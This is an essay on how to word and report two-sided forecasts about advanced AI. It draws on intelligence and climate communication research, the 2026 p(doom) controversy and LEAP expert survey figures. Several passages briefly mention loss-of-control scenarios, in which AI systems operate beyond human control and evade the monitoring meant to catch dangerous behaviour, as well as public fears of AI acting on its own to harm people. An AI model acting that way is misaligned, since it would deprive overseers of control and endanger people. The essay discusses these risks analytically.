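Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success", which he took as favourable. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, had expected people to understand "a fair chance" as "not too good". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells the story as a warning about vague language.

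The phrase was vague, and it also drew attention to one outcome over the other. "There is a chance that the plan will work" makes readers think of reasons it might work, while "It is doubtful that the plan will work" makes them think of reasons it might not. Both can mean 30%, but people who hear the first are more likely to go ahead with the plan. Mastrandrea and colleagues note a related effect, that people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. They suggest considering statements that give both figures.

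If ending most diseases and a catastrophe each have a 30% probability, a writer who wants to promote AI could therefore say that there is "a chance" of ending most diseases and that a catastrophe is "doubtful". An opponent could swap the two terms, and neither would have misstated the probabilities.

Official scales remove some of this freedom, but their terms for low probabilities are all negative. On the IPCC scale, every phrase for a probability below a third is a form of "unlikely". The US scale uses "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "almost no chance" for everything below 45%, and its permitted synonyms, such as "improbable" and "remote", are also negative. The smaller peak of a forecast nearly always falls in these ranges, so an analyst who follows the rules will describe a 30% risk of catastrophe with a word that directs attention to why it won't happen.

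### What rounding to a few words costs

Some analysts defend using words instead of numbers because, they say, numbers imply more precision than anyone has about world politics. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the range it fell into, as if the forecaster had used a phrase. The table shows how much this increased the error, measured by Brier scores, on average.

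| | Seven US phrases | Three equal steps | Two equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236% | 562% |

The three steps stand for "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, which many analysts use as if they were probabilities. The two steps stand for phrases such as "we judge that", from which readers learn only that something is more likely than not.

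Replacing numerical forecasts with seven phrases reduced the average forecaster's accuracy very little, so the case against the phrases is weaker than the story of the Bay of Pigs suggests. The best forecasters lost more accuracy, especially at the ends of the scale. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts using seven equal ranges, the superforecasters' error rose by 86% on average for forecasts below about 14%, but by only 1.8% for forecasts near 50%. For forecasters in general, rounding the lowest estimates often did not reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it, perhaps because many of those estimates were too extreme.

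These forecasts looked 76 days ahead on average, so they can't show whether an expert's 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is more informative than "almost no chance". But the Brier score is a poor measure of the harm from rounding when the event is rare and disastrous. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at 0.1%, and an analyst rounds it to 3%, the middle of the lowest US range. If extinction doesn't happen, the score worsens by less than 0.001. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000, however, the expected loss rises from 1 to 30, which could change how much a government is willing to spend.

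The best-known AI estimates also fit these scales poorly. The median researcher's 5% is exactly on the border between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely" on the US scale. On the IPCC scale it is in the middle of "very unlikely", which also covers 1% and 9%. If a safeguard is worth buying only when the risk exceeds 5%, a minister can't decide from the IPCC phrase whether to buy it.

*Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece by a former analyst in The Cipher Brief, argues for a probability scale with four steps instead of seven. The analyst has written and edited thousands of assessments and says very few of them used the official scale. A simpler scale might well get more use. But the piece treats "unlikely" as anything below 30%, so the word would cover both the sceptics' 0.1% and the worried group's 25% in the adversarial collaboration.

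### How AI surveys and reports word the extremes

Problems with wording can begin in the survey. Grace and colleagues gave respondents the label "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", which uses the worst outcome as the example of a broad category that might also include permanent dictatorship. A journalist who reports the 5% median as the chance of extinction leaves out the other disasters that respondents may have had in mind.

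The example at the good end, "rapid growth in human flourishing", is much milder. A respondent guided by the examples might count a prosperous century as extremely good but hesitate to count a terrible one as extremely bad, because people survived it. The two percentages would then describe outcomes that aren't equally extreme, and comparing them would make the future look better than the respondent expects. A label that states a boundary, such as "kills more than a tenth of humanity", avoids this problem at the bad end. An equally clear boundary for a very good future is harder to find.

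Readers may also interpret likelihood words differently depending on how serious the consequences seem, as Mastrandrea and colleagues warn. "Very unlikely" may therefore mean something different before "human extinction" than before "a mild recession".

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes to governments how experts disagree about "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. According to the report, some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others consider them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" because they could be so severe.

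Unlike an average, this shows readers that experts disagree and why. According to Bengio and colleagues, experts disagree about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Some sceptics think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, and others think that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Ministers could ask for research on each of these points.

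But an expert who puts the risk at 1% could hold both positions, calling it implausible but still worth attention given what is at stake. "Sufficiently likely" combines a probability with a judgment about how much safety is worth, so two experts who give the same probability could take different positions. Readers also can't tell from "some" and "others" how many experts hold each view. Bengio and colleagues use numerical forecasts of AI capabilities elsewhere, but their discussion of loss of control contains no probabilities that would settle these questions.

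They also call it "plausible" that AI progress will slow or plateau by 2030, that it will continue at its current rate and that it will accelerate dramatically. Readers can't tell from this whether the experts expect mostly steady progress or one of the extremes. An older survey suggests that words like "plausible" are especially hard to interpret. According to a CIA article on estimative expressions, the 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers surveyed largely agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on "possible".

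Bengio and colleagues' discussion of jobs is more informative because it includes a condition, so readers know what to watch for even without a probability. Some economists argue that wages and employment will fall significantly if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks, while others expect modest effects. They disagree partly about whether AI will come to do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

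The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also describes both extremes in words, without giving either a probability. Its executive summary calls the potential benefits "enormous" and warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" is accurate whether the risk is 0.1% or 60%, so sceptics and worried experts could all accept the sentence. That helps an international panel of 40 people reach agreement, but it is of little use to a finance ministry.

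Intelligence agencies can publish a disagreement without merging the different views. ODNI requires analysts to tell readers about significant differences between agencies. Friedman and colleagues describe a 2017 US assessment that Russia's president had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in this judgment, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could see how confident each agency was, but not how probable each thought the judgment was.

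### A statement in two parts

A better sentence would give each end of the forecast its own phrase and number, then explain the disagreement. Suppose a panel of 20 experts is split evenly into two camps.

| | Far better for most people | In between | Lasting catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried camp | 15% | 25% | 60% |
| Hopeful camp | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Average | 40% | 25% | 35% |

On the US scale, an analyst would have to write that AI is unlikely to make life far better and unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Readers would conclude that nothing much will happen, though that is the least probable of the three outcomes. On the IPCC scale, both extremes are "about as likely as not", which sounds as if the experts have no idea.

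An improved version would put the numbers first and use neutral phrases that point towards each outcome:

*On average, the experts give a 40% chance, a substantial one, that AI will make life far better for most people. They give a 35% chance, also substantial, that it will cause a lasting catastrophe, which leaves 25% for everything in between. Ten of the 20 put the catastrophe at 60%, mainly because they doubt that people can control systems more capable than themselves. The other ten put it at 10%, mainly because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.*

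If all 20 experts had given the average forecast, the last two sentences would be false. The analyst would instead write that the experts largely agree on these figures, and name the event they think will determine which of the two futures occurs.

This statement still has weaknesses. "Substantial" is on neither official scale and adds little to the numbers, except for readers who prefer words. The statement is also long, and a headline writer could keep only the 35%. Putting both percentages in the opening sentence would make that more difficult, but the sentence would be harder to read. The explanation is only as good as the survey behind it. Experts may give a reason that sounds respectable instead of the one that persuaded them, and experts who give the same number may have different reasons for it.

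The format could also make a forecast look two-peaked when it isn't. A two-part sentence about the extreme outcomes in the survey by Grace and colleagues would sound dramatic but leave out the milder outcomes, which the typical researcher thought more likely. Stating the probability of the middle outcomes prevents this, so analysts shouldn't cut it to save space.

The experiments on likelihood phrases don't settle whether readers would understand a two-peaked forecast written with them. One sentence in Budescu and colleagues' 2009 study used two phrases, calling a recent half-century "very likely" the warmest in 500 years and "likely" the warmest in 1,300. But volunteers gave only one best estimate per sentence, and both claims supported the same conclusion. A suitable test would show people the forecast, take it away, and ask them for the chances of the good outcome, the catastrophe and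 the middle. The wording would have failed if many people said the middle was the most probable.

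## Do policymakers and the public accept a forecast that points both ways?

A reader can understand a two-peaked forecast and still reject it. Officials may trust their own judgment over the forecast, and the public may decide that experts who disagree don't know what they are talking about. Most of the evidence comes from climate policy, intelligence analysis and insurance.

### Climate negotiators in Paris

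For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. More than half were negotiators, and eight headed their delegations. Each estimated the probability that warming by 2100 would be less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C. They then saw 30 climate models' projections for one specified emissions path and gave their probabilities again for that path.

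Every group saw a box covering the middle 90% of the projections, with a line at the mean. One group saw only this, another also saw a dot for each model outside the box, and a third also saw a dot for every model.

Only 19% of respondents adopted the models' forecast almost exactly. Another 61% moved towards it, and 18% did not change any of their four probabilities. The average distance between respondents' probabilities and the models' forecast fell from 0.41 to 0.32 on the researchers' measure, a drop of less than a quarter.

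Policymakers who saw a dot for every climate model were more likely to move towards the forecast, except for warming of more than 4°C, where the dots gave no advantage. That is discouraging for AI, because officials most need to take in the worst outcome. A comparison group of more than 100 European business students started with similar beliefs and ended closer to the models than the policymakers did, but the format made no difference to them, so a test on students alone would have missed its effect on policymakers.

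Bosetti and colleagues suggest several reasons for the policymakers' resistance. The policymakers were more confident in their first answers than the students were. Negotiators, whose answers stayed further from the models than other policymakers' did, may have been reluctant to depart from their country's position. Some respondents may also have estimated how much warming they expected overall rather than how much would follow from the specified emissions.

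The same confusion could easily affect conditional forecasts of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe if progress is rapid. A minister who doubts that progress will be rapid may lower the 10%, and an analyst may then lower it again by multiplying it by the probability of rapid progress.

Bosetti and colleagues consider it rational for anyone without special knowledge to adopt the models' forecast. It is harder to say the same of AI forecasts, which aren't based on physical models, so an official who gives them only partial weight isn't necessarily making a mistake.

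Only 18% of the respondents gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, and the researchers had to rescale the rest. If people who use climate science in their work find this difficult, an AI report should state the probability of the middle outcomes rather than leave officials to work it out by subtraction.

### From 95% to a coin toss

In spring 2011 US President Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. In the accounts that *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) draws on, the head of the CIA team on the case put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%. Most advisers said about 80%, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%, and a few people said 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion" and concluded that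 the odds were about 50/50.

The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. The lowest estimate came from a "red team" whose job was to argue against the evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser think it deserved less weight. Without it, the average is 78%. If the raid had been worth its risks only above 60%, for example, it would have been justified at 69% but not at 50%. Obama ordered the raid and bin Laden was there, so losing this information did no visible harm.

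*The Point Of Probabilities*, published on the economist John Kay's website, argues that when Obama said "a flip of the coin", he meant that he had to decide without knowing, rather than giving a probability. A week after the raid, in a television interview that WUSF (2014) later replayed, Obama called it "a 55-45 situation" and added that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. That remark fits both readings. If Kay's is right, the advisers' numbers had even less influence than Friedman and Zeckhauser suppose.

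Calling the odds a coin toss also left out why the advisers disagreed. Morell said that they all had the same intelligence and differed because of their past experience. His own caution came from having taken part in the debate over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. A president told only "50/50" would not know to ask whether Iraq was a good comparison.

Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend giving a decision maker one probability and saying how far it might shift with new information. This would distinguish panel A from panel B, which both average 50%, because only panel B's estimate would jump to 0% or 100% if the experts' dispute were settled. But the method suits yes-or-no questions, as Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge. A forecast with substantial probability on both a very good and a very bad outcome needs at least one number for each.

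Officials want short messages, and two numbers with a reason are still short. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, quotes a general in the US Army Corps of Engineers who told atmospheric scientists that 61 models of a storm track didn't help him and that he wanted "less data and more decision-level information". His complaint about 61 tracks was fair, but it doesn't justify leaving out the uncertainty. In LeClerc's experiments, people without special training consistently made better weather and climate decisions when forecasts included uncertainty.

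### Two experts who contradict each other

Suppose two experts both say that a medicine helps between 30% and 70% of patients. Two others contradict each other, one saying exactly 30% and the other exactly 70%. Both pairs leave the patient with the same range, yet people generally prefer the pair that agrees. *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) found this preference in three studies and also found that people considered contradictory sources less credible. When sources disagree, the listener remains uncertain and also has to disagree with at least one of them.

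This does not hold everywhere, which weakens the argument against telling the public that AI experts form camps. Smithson found that when the possible outcome was bad, people were almost evenly split between the two kinds of source. When the bad outcome was also very probable, they tended to prefer the conflicting sources, perhaps because the disagreement left some hope. The conflicting sources lost credibility in either case.

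People's dislike of conflicting forecasts may also depend on seeing a vaguer alternative. In the experiment in *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, people overwhelmingly avoided a lottery with conflicting odds when the alternative was an otherwise identical lottery with vague odds. When the alternative was a small certain payment, it made no difference whether the lottery's odds were conflicting or vague. Someone who reads one report about AI is closer to the second situation, because they have no vaguer version to compare it with.

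Professional insurers charged only slightly more when forecasters contradicted each other than when they agreed on a range. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 people at US insurance companies what they would charge to cover a home against $100,000 of damage. Two risk-modelling firms had estimated the yearly chance of damage. Either both said 1%, or both said somewhere from 0.5% to 2%, or one said 0.5% and the other 2%. On average, insurers charged 25% more when the firms agreed on the range than when both said 1%, and 30% more when the firms contradicted each other.

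The difference between 25% and 30% was small enough to be chance. For house fires, insurers charged 8.3% less when the firms contradicted each other than when they agreed on a range. The increase over the first case is also weaker evidence that insurers dislike uncertainty than it seems, because 0.5% and 2% average 1.25%, which alone justifies charging 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues checked for this, but they give the expected loss as $1,125 when it should be $1,250. Averaging probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since median premiums rose by at least 50%.

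Their questions about the two firms are more useful for AI forecasts. When both firms said 1% for house fires, 58% of insurers agreed that both had done their work very well, but only 20% agreed when the firms contradicted each other. For floods and hurricanes, the contradiction made no significant difference. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, so they may expect competent firms to agree. Forecasters of advanced AI have less data than hurricane modellers do, and a report may protect the experts' credibility by explaining this before it presents the camps.

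Research with a more ordinary public supports this idea. In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) found that contradictory information weakened people's preference for an option partly because they trusted its sources less. The contradiction weakened that preference less when the researchers offset the loss of credibility. The sources in their first experiment were bloggers recommending things like headphones and shares, so the effect may differ for scientists talking about extinction.

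According to *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, people also tend to make more pessimistic estimates when sources contradict each other than when they agree on a vague one, possibly because the most cautious estimate seems prudent. Obama's figure was similarly close to the lower estimates. Readers of a divided AI panel might therefore end up closer to the worried camp than the panel's average is.

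More worry does not necessarily lead to more action. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, a paper on climate projections, cites research in which people who believed scientists disagreed about climate change were less willing to support measures against it. Presenting AI experts as two camps could make the same audience more worried about AI and less willing to support measures to address the risks.

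### Remembering 30% and planning for zero

People can also know both probabilities and use only one. Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020), in *Belief digitization*, ran eight studies in which participants learned of two explanations, one more plausible than the other. Participants acknowledged that the less plausible one might be true, but when they used the explanations to predict something else, they reasoned as if the more plausible one were certain.

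Suppose an economist gives a 30% chance that AI automates research and growth is around 15%, and a 70% chance that it doesn't and growth is around 2%. The overall chance of growth above 10% is about 26%. An official who treats the likelier scenario as certain will put that chance close to zero, even if they can correctly repeat that research automation has a 30% chance.

To test a two-peaked forecast, researchers need to ask readers to make a prediction or decision that depends on the smaller peak, as well as to recall the probabilities.

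*The Binary Bias* (Fisher and Keil, 2018) reports a different distortion. When people sum up evidence, they tend to sort it into two bins, such as "for" and "against", and compare the bins without giving enough weight to how strong each piece is. Suppose ten experts rate the likely effect of AI from −5 to +5, and six say +1 while four say −5. The average is −1.4, but a reader who counts six optimists against four pessimists will conclude that the outlook is mildly good.

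Reporting only how many experts are in each camp makes this mistake more likely. Stating each camp's figures next to its size should help, though it may not fully stop readers from sorting out of habit.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, showed a representative sample of Americans predictions of how far the sea would rise. Adding both a best and a worst case increased people's trust in the scientists and their acceptance of the message, but adding only a worst case did not. The increase in trust is evidence against what officials often fear, that the public will stop trusting experts who admit how little they know.

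The gain in trust from giving both ends of the forecast disappeared when the message also said that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to quantify the full effects. Nobody can set reliable limits on what advanced AI might do, so an honest AI forecast needs a similar admission, and its writers may not gain trust by giving both ends.

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found a less encouraging result in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Communicating uncertainty slightly reduced trust in the numbers and in their source. The reduction came mostly from uncertainty expressed in words, while numerical ranges reduced trust very little.

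The study of predictions found a gain, while van der Bles and colleagues, who studied facts, found a small loss, perhaps because people expect predictions to be uncertain but expect facts to be known. Both studies suggest that the public tolerates uncertainty when it is given explicit numerical limits, and that publishing "some experts are worried" is riskier than publishing each camp's percentages. Neither study tested a forecast in which the middle outcomes were unlikely.

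Another argument for giving a single figure is that people read what they want into a wide range, as Dieckmann and colleagues found. The usual reply is that hiding the range loses trust later, when the single figure turns out wrong. McMahon and colleagues' experiment on inflation charts gives this reply some support, because a large error put people off a single-line forecast more than a fan chart. The East Grand Forks mayor's complaint about having relied on the flood forecast also gives it some support.

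It could take decades to find out whether an AI forecast was right, so giving a single figure is tempting for officials who will have left office by then. But the public may learn much sooner, from another source, that the forecast was a range.

### "Over 10%" in September 2026

In early September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that his post had over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly supported him. He wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and that he personally put the chance at over 10% within the next decade.

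Such estimates were years old, but millions of people were seeing them for the first time. Many read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or a calculated attempt to advertise Anthropic's power shortly before it sold shares to the public. Such suspicion probably reduces trust. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports an experiment in which average trust in a dissenting scientist was 3.96 when the scientist had a vested interest and 4.95 otherwise. The relevance of the scientist's expertise made a larger difference, with trust averaging 3.39 when the expertise was unrelated and 5.52 when it was relevant. Hubinger had relevant expertise, but his employer had money at stake.

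Axios also reported that in a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but that people outside compared it with the risks they accept from an aircraft or a drug, where one in ten would be intolerable. That comparison is reasonable if the number is a sincere probability. Forecasters should say so if they only mean "we have no idea".

The figure could be misread in other ways too. "Over 10%" is a lower limit, so someone who puts the probability at 11% or at 60% could have written it. Like any p(doom), it also leaves out how good the other outcomes might be.

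Some details changed as the story spread. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) changed "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which is about six years too early. Its table of p(doom) figures gives 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but Axios describes his 25% as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) has extinction in its headline, but it quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

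### A hunch with a percent sign

Shendruk's main objection is that p(doom) isn't a statistic. Nobody has measured anything, there is no agreed method, and there are no past extinctions from which to calculate a rate. She calls the number "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging many such numbers produces another baseless number. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that people who forecast extinction have no special knowledge that makes their hunches better than anyone else's. Even Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, partly agrees. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

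Friedman and Zeckhauser had answered part of this objection in their work on intelligence analysis. They argue that stating a probability makes clear what a person believes without claiming precision. To find the number, they suggest imagining a choice between two bets for the same prize. The person wins the first if a certain event happens, and the second if an experimenter draws a red marble from an urn of 100. If they prefer to bet on the event when 30 marbles are red, they think its probability is at least 30%. The number of red marbles that makes the two bets equally attractive gives their probability as a percentage, however poor the evidence.

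That shows the number has a meaning but, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, not that anyone should believe it. The 170-fold gap that remained between sceptics and worried forecasters after their long debate is a reason for caution. But refusing to give numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. A government that ignores the risk because nobody can calculate it is assuming, without data, that the probability is too low to matter.

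Shendruk adds that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because nobody would have been left to record a correct prediction. Her complaint about borrowed authority is stronger, since a reader who sees "10%" from a senior scientist may well assume that someone calculated it. Writers can prevent this by calling the figure a judgment, saying whose it is and giving the main reason for it.

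### What the public already believed

Polls from the following weeks suggest that many Americans already saw both good and bad possibilities in AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported optimism about scientific advances and worry about jobs, with more pessimism than optimism overall. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

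A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC had similar results. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on 8 October that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation.

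These answers don't show what the September argument changed, because they include no comparison with the weeks before it. They also record hopes, fears and priorities, not probabilities, so someone who wants AI to slow down might put the risk at 1% or at 50%. But they are evidence that the public can hold a hopeful and a frightening possibility in mind together.

Kestin and Soares measured a change at their Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values.

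Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and six lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The share of the audience who felt very or completely confident in their answer rose from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among newcomers.

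A conversation with arguments on both sides left this audience more certain, whereas Obama had complained that conflicting advice confused him. Hearing reasons as well as numbers may have helped. But these listeners had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two researchers.

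Before the talk, the median answer was 40% to 60%, which the survey labelled "roughly a coin flip". As with Obama's 50/50, some people may have chosen it to say that they didn't know. Everyone heard the same case in the same form, and the survey asked only about the bad outcome, so it can't show whether people would have been more or less willing to accept a forecast that also gave the chance of a very good outcome.

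## How would one report a real AI forecast without losing either end?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecast the harm and the good that AI might do in two separate surveys, which the institute calls waves. Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. Wave 10, from 16 June to 7 July, covered health, growth and happiness. For many of the questions, panelists gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030.

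| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

A catastrophe here means AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. US life expectancy is now 79, and the three diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, so the experts expect improvement even if AI advances slowly.

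With rapid progress, the median expert also expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and saw a one-in-ten chance that growth would reach at least 10%. Happiness is the exception, as most groups expected it to rise only slightly however fast AI advances. People rated their lives at 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and these groups' median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some panelists doubted that the new wealth would be widely shared, or feared a "crisis in human purpose".

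### What one number would say

Experts in Wave 9 also answered the catastrophe question without assuming any scenario. Their median answers were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). One journalist could therefore write "Experts see 5% risk of AI catastrophe" and another "Rapid AI progress could add 16 years to American lives". Both headlines match the survey, but their readers would expect very different futures. Readers of the second would also credit rapid progress with six extra years of life that the experts expect anyway.

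A single number can also make surveys look further apart than they are. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (July 2026) reported a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do enough harm to kill millions of people. The figure came from a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The gap between that figure and LEAP's 0.3% by 2030 looks like a huge disagreement.

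Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it kills more than a million people, does more than $100 billion in damage or destroys democratic norms. LEAP's definition of catastrophe requires more than 800 million deaths. When LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage, the median expert put the chance at 62% by 2050, compared with 2% for the catastrophe. A headline about the chance of "catastrophe" could use either number if it doesn't give the threshold.

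### What the scenarios mean

"Slow" and "rapid" mean little to a reader who has not seen the survey. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises much the same scenarios for a survey of economists and others. All three scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it.

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It can review research literature like a good PhD student and do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
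- With moderate progress, AI can do almost all such jobs of up to five days, robots wash dishes as fast as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that human drivers can.
- With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, write a prize-worthy book and negotiate the contract for it.

Even the slow scenario has household robots loading dishwashers by 2030, but forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, according to a comment on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A briefing should therefore call this scenario "slow progress or less".

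The UK government has briefed policymakers in a similar way. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five futures, grouped by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030.

### Both ends in each scenario

The good and bad forecasts for one scenario belong in the same column, because they describe the same world. LEAP published them in separate posts several weeks apart, so someone who read only one post would miss either the good forecasts or the bad ones.

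The good and bad ends are hard to weigh against each other because they come in different forms. The bad end is the probability of passing a threshold, while 95 years is a middle estimate, and the true figure could be higher or lower. Only the growth forecast has a high end that is also a probability of passing a threshold. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gives a 10% chance to growth of at least 10% in 2050 and the same chance to a catastrophe by 2100. Even these aren't direct opposites, because the dates differ and fast growth may not make the future good.

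The two ends can also both come true. AI could cause a catastrophe in 2045, and the survivors' descendants could still have a life expectancy of 95 in 2100. A briefing therefore shouldn't present the figures as a choice between long lives and disaster. The figures also don't amount to a two-peaked forecast, because they don't show how good the future would be without a catastrophe.

Deaths are only one kind of bad outcome. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. A minister should hear this too, because it is more likely than the catastrophe and would happen much sooner.

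### How far the experts disagree, and why

The published summaries of Waves 9 and 10 give neither figures for the moderate scenario nor the spread of the experts' answers on catastrophe. The panel's longer reports, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), also give the range that contains the middle half of the answers. The shares of experts who put the probability of catastrophe above 1%, 10% and 25% would be even more informative, and the institute could calculate them from the individual answers. A writer without these shares can still report that half of the experts gave figures at or above the median.

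Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s if AI progressed rapidly, while AI experts in the same survey expected 5.3%. A finance ministry that sees only LEAP's 5% won't know that the economists expected slower growth.

AI models have given higher forecasts than LEAP's experts. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading models about a similar catastrophe, and their median forecast was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Their individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. These forecasts deserve attention because a model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July. But they belong on a separate line, because adding four models to the panel would change its median, and readers couldn't tell whose opinion had changed.

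In explaining their answers, optimistic and pessimistic panelists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. Some panelists thought AI was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Two people who expect the same AI-assisted pandemic might therefore disagree on whether AI caused it.

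Many panelists doubted that new treatments would do much against tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in the near term, because people die of these diseases mainly where health systems are weak and incomes are low. Several others expected AI to reduce poverty itself.

### What would change the forecast

A briefing should name events that would make one scenario more likely, so that officials can tell when the briefing is out of date. One useful measure is how long human experts take to do the software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. When Wave 8 of the expert survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record in tests by the research organisation METR was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

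There had been a similar surprise before. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that 33% was only five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. That makes the jump less dramatic, but it still happened years ahead of the forecast.

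Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. AI experts had expected too little progress, and superforecasters had expected even less. Only AI company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. This is a good reason to give rapid progress more weight now than forecasters did a year ago.

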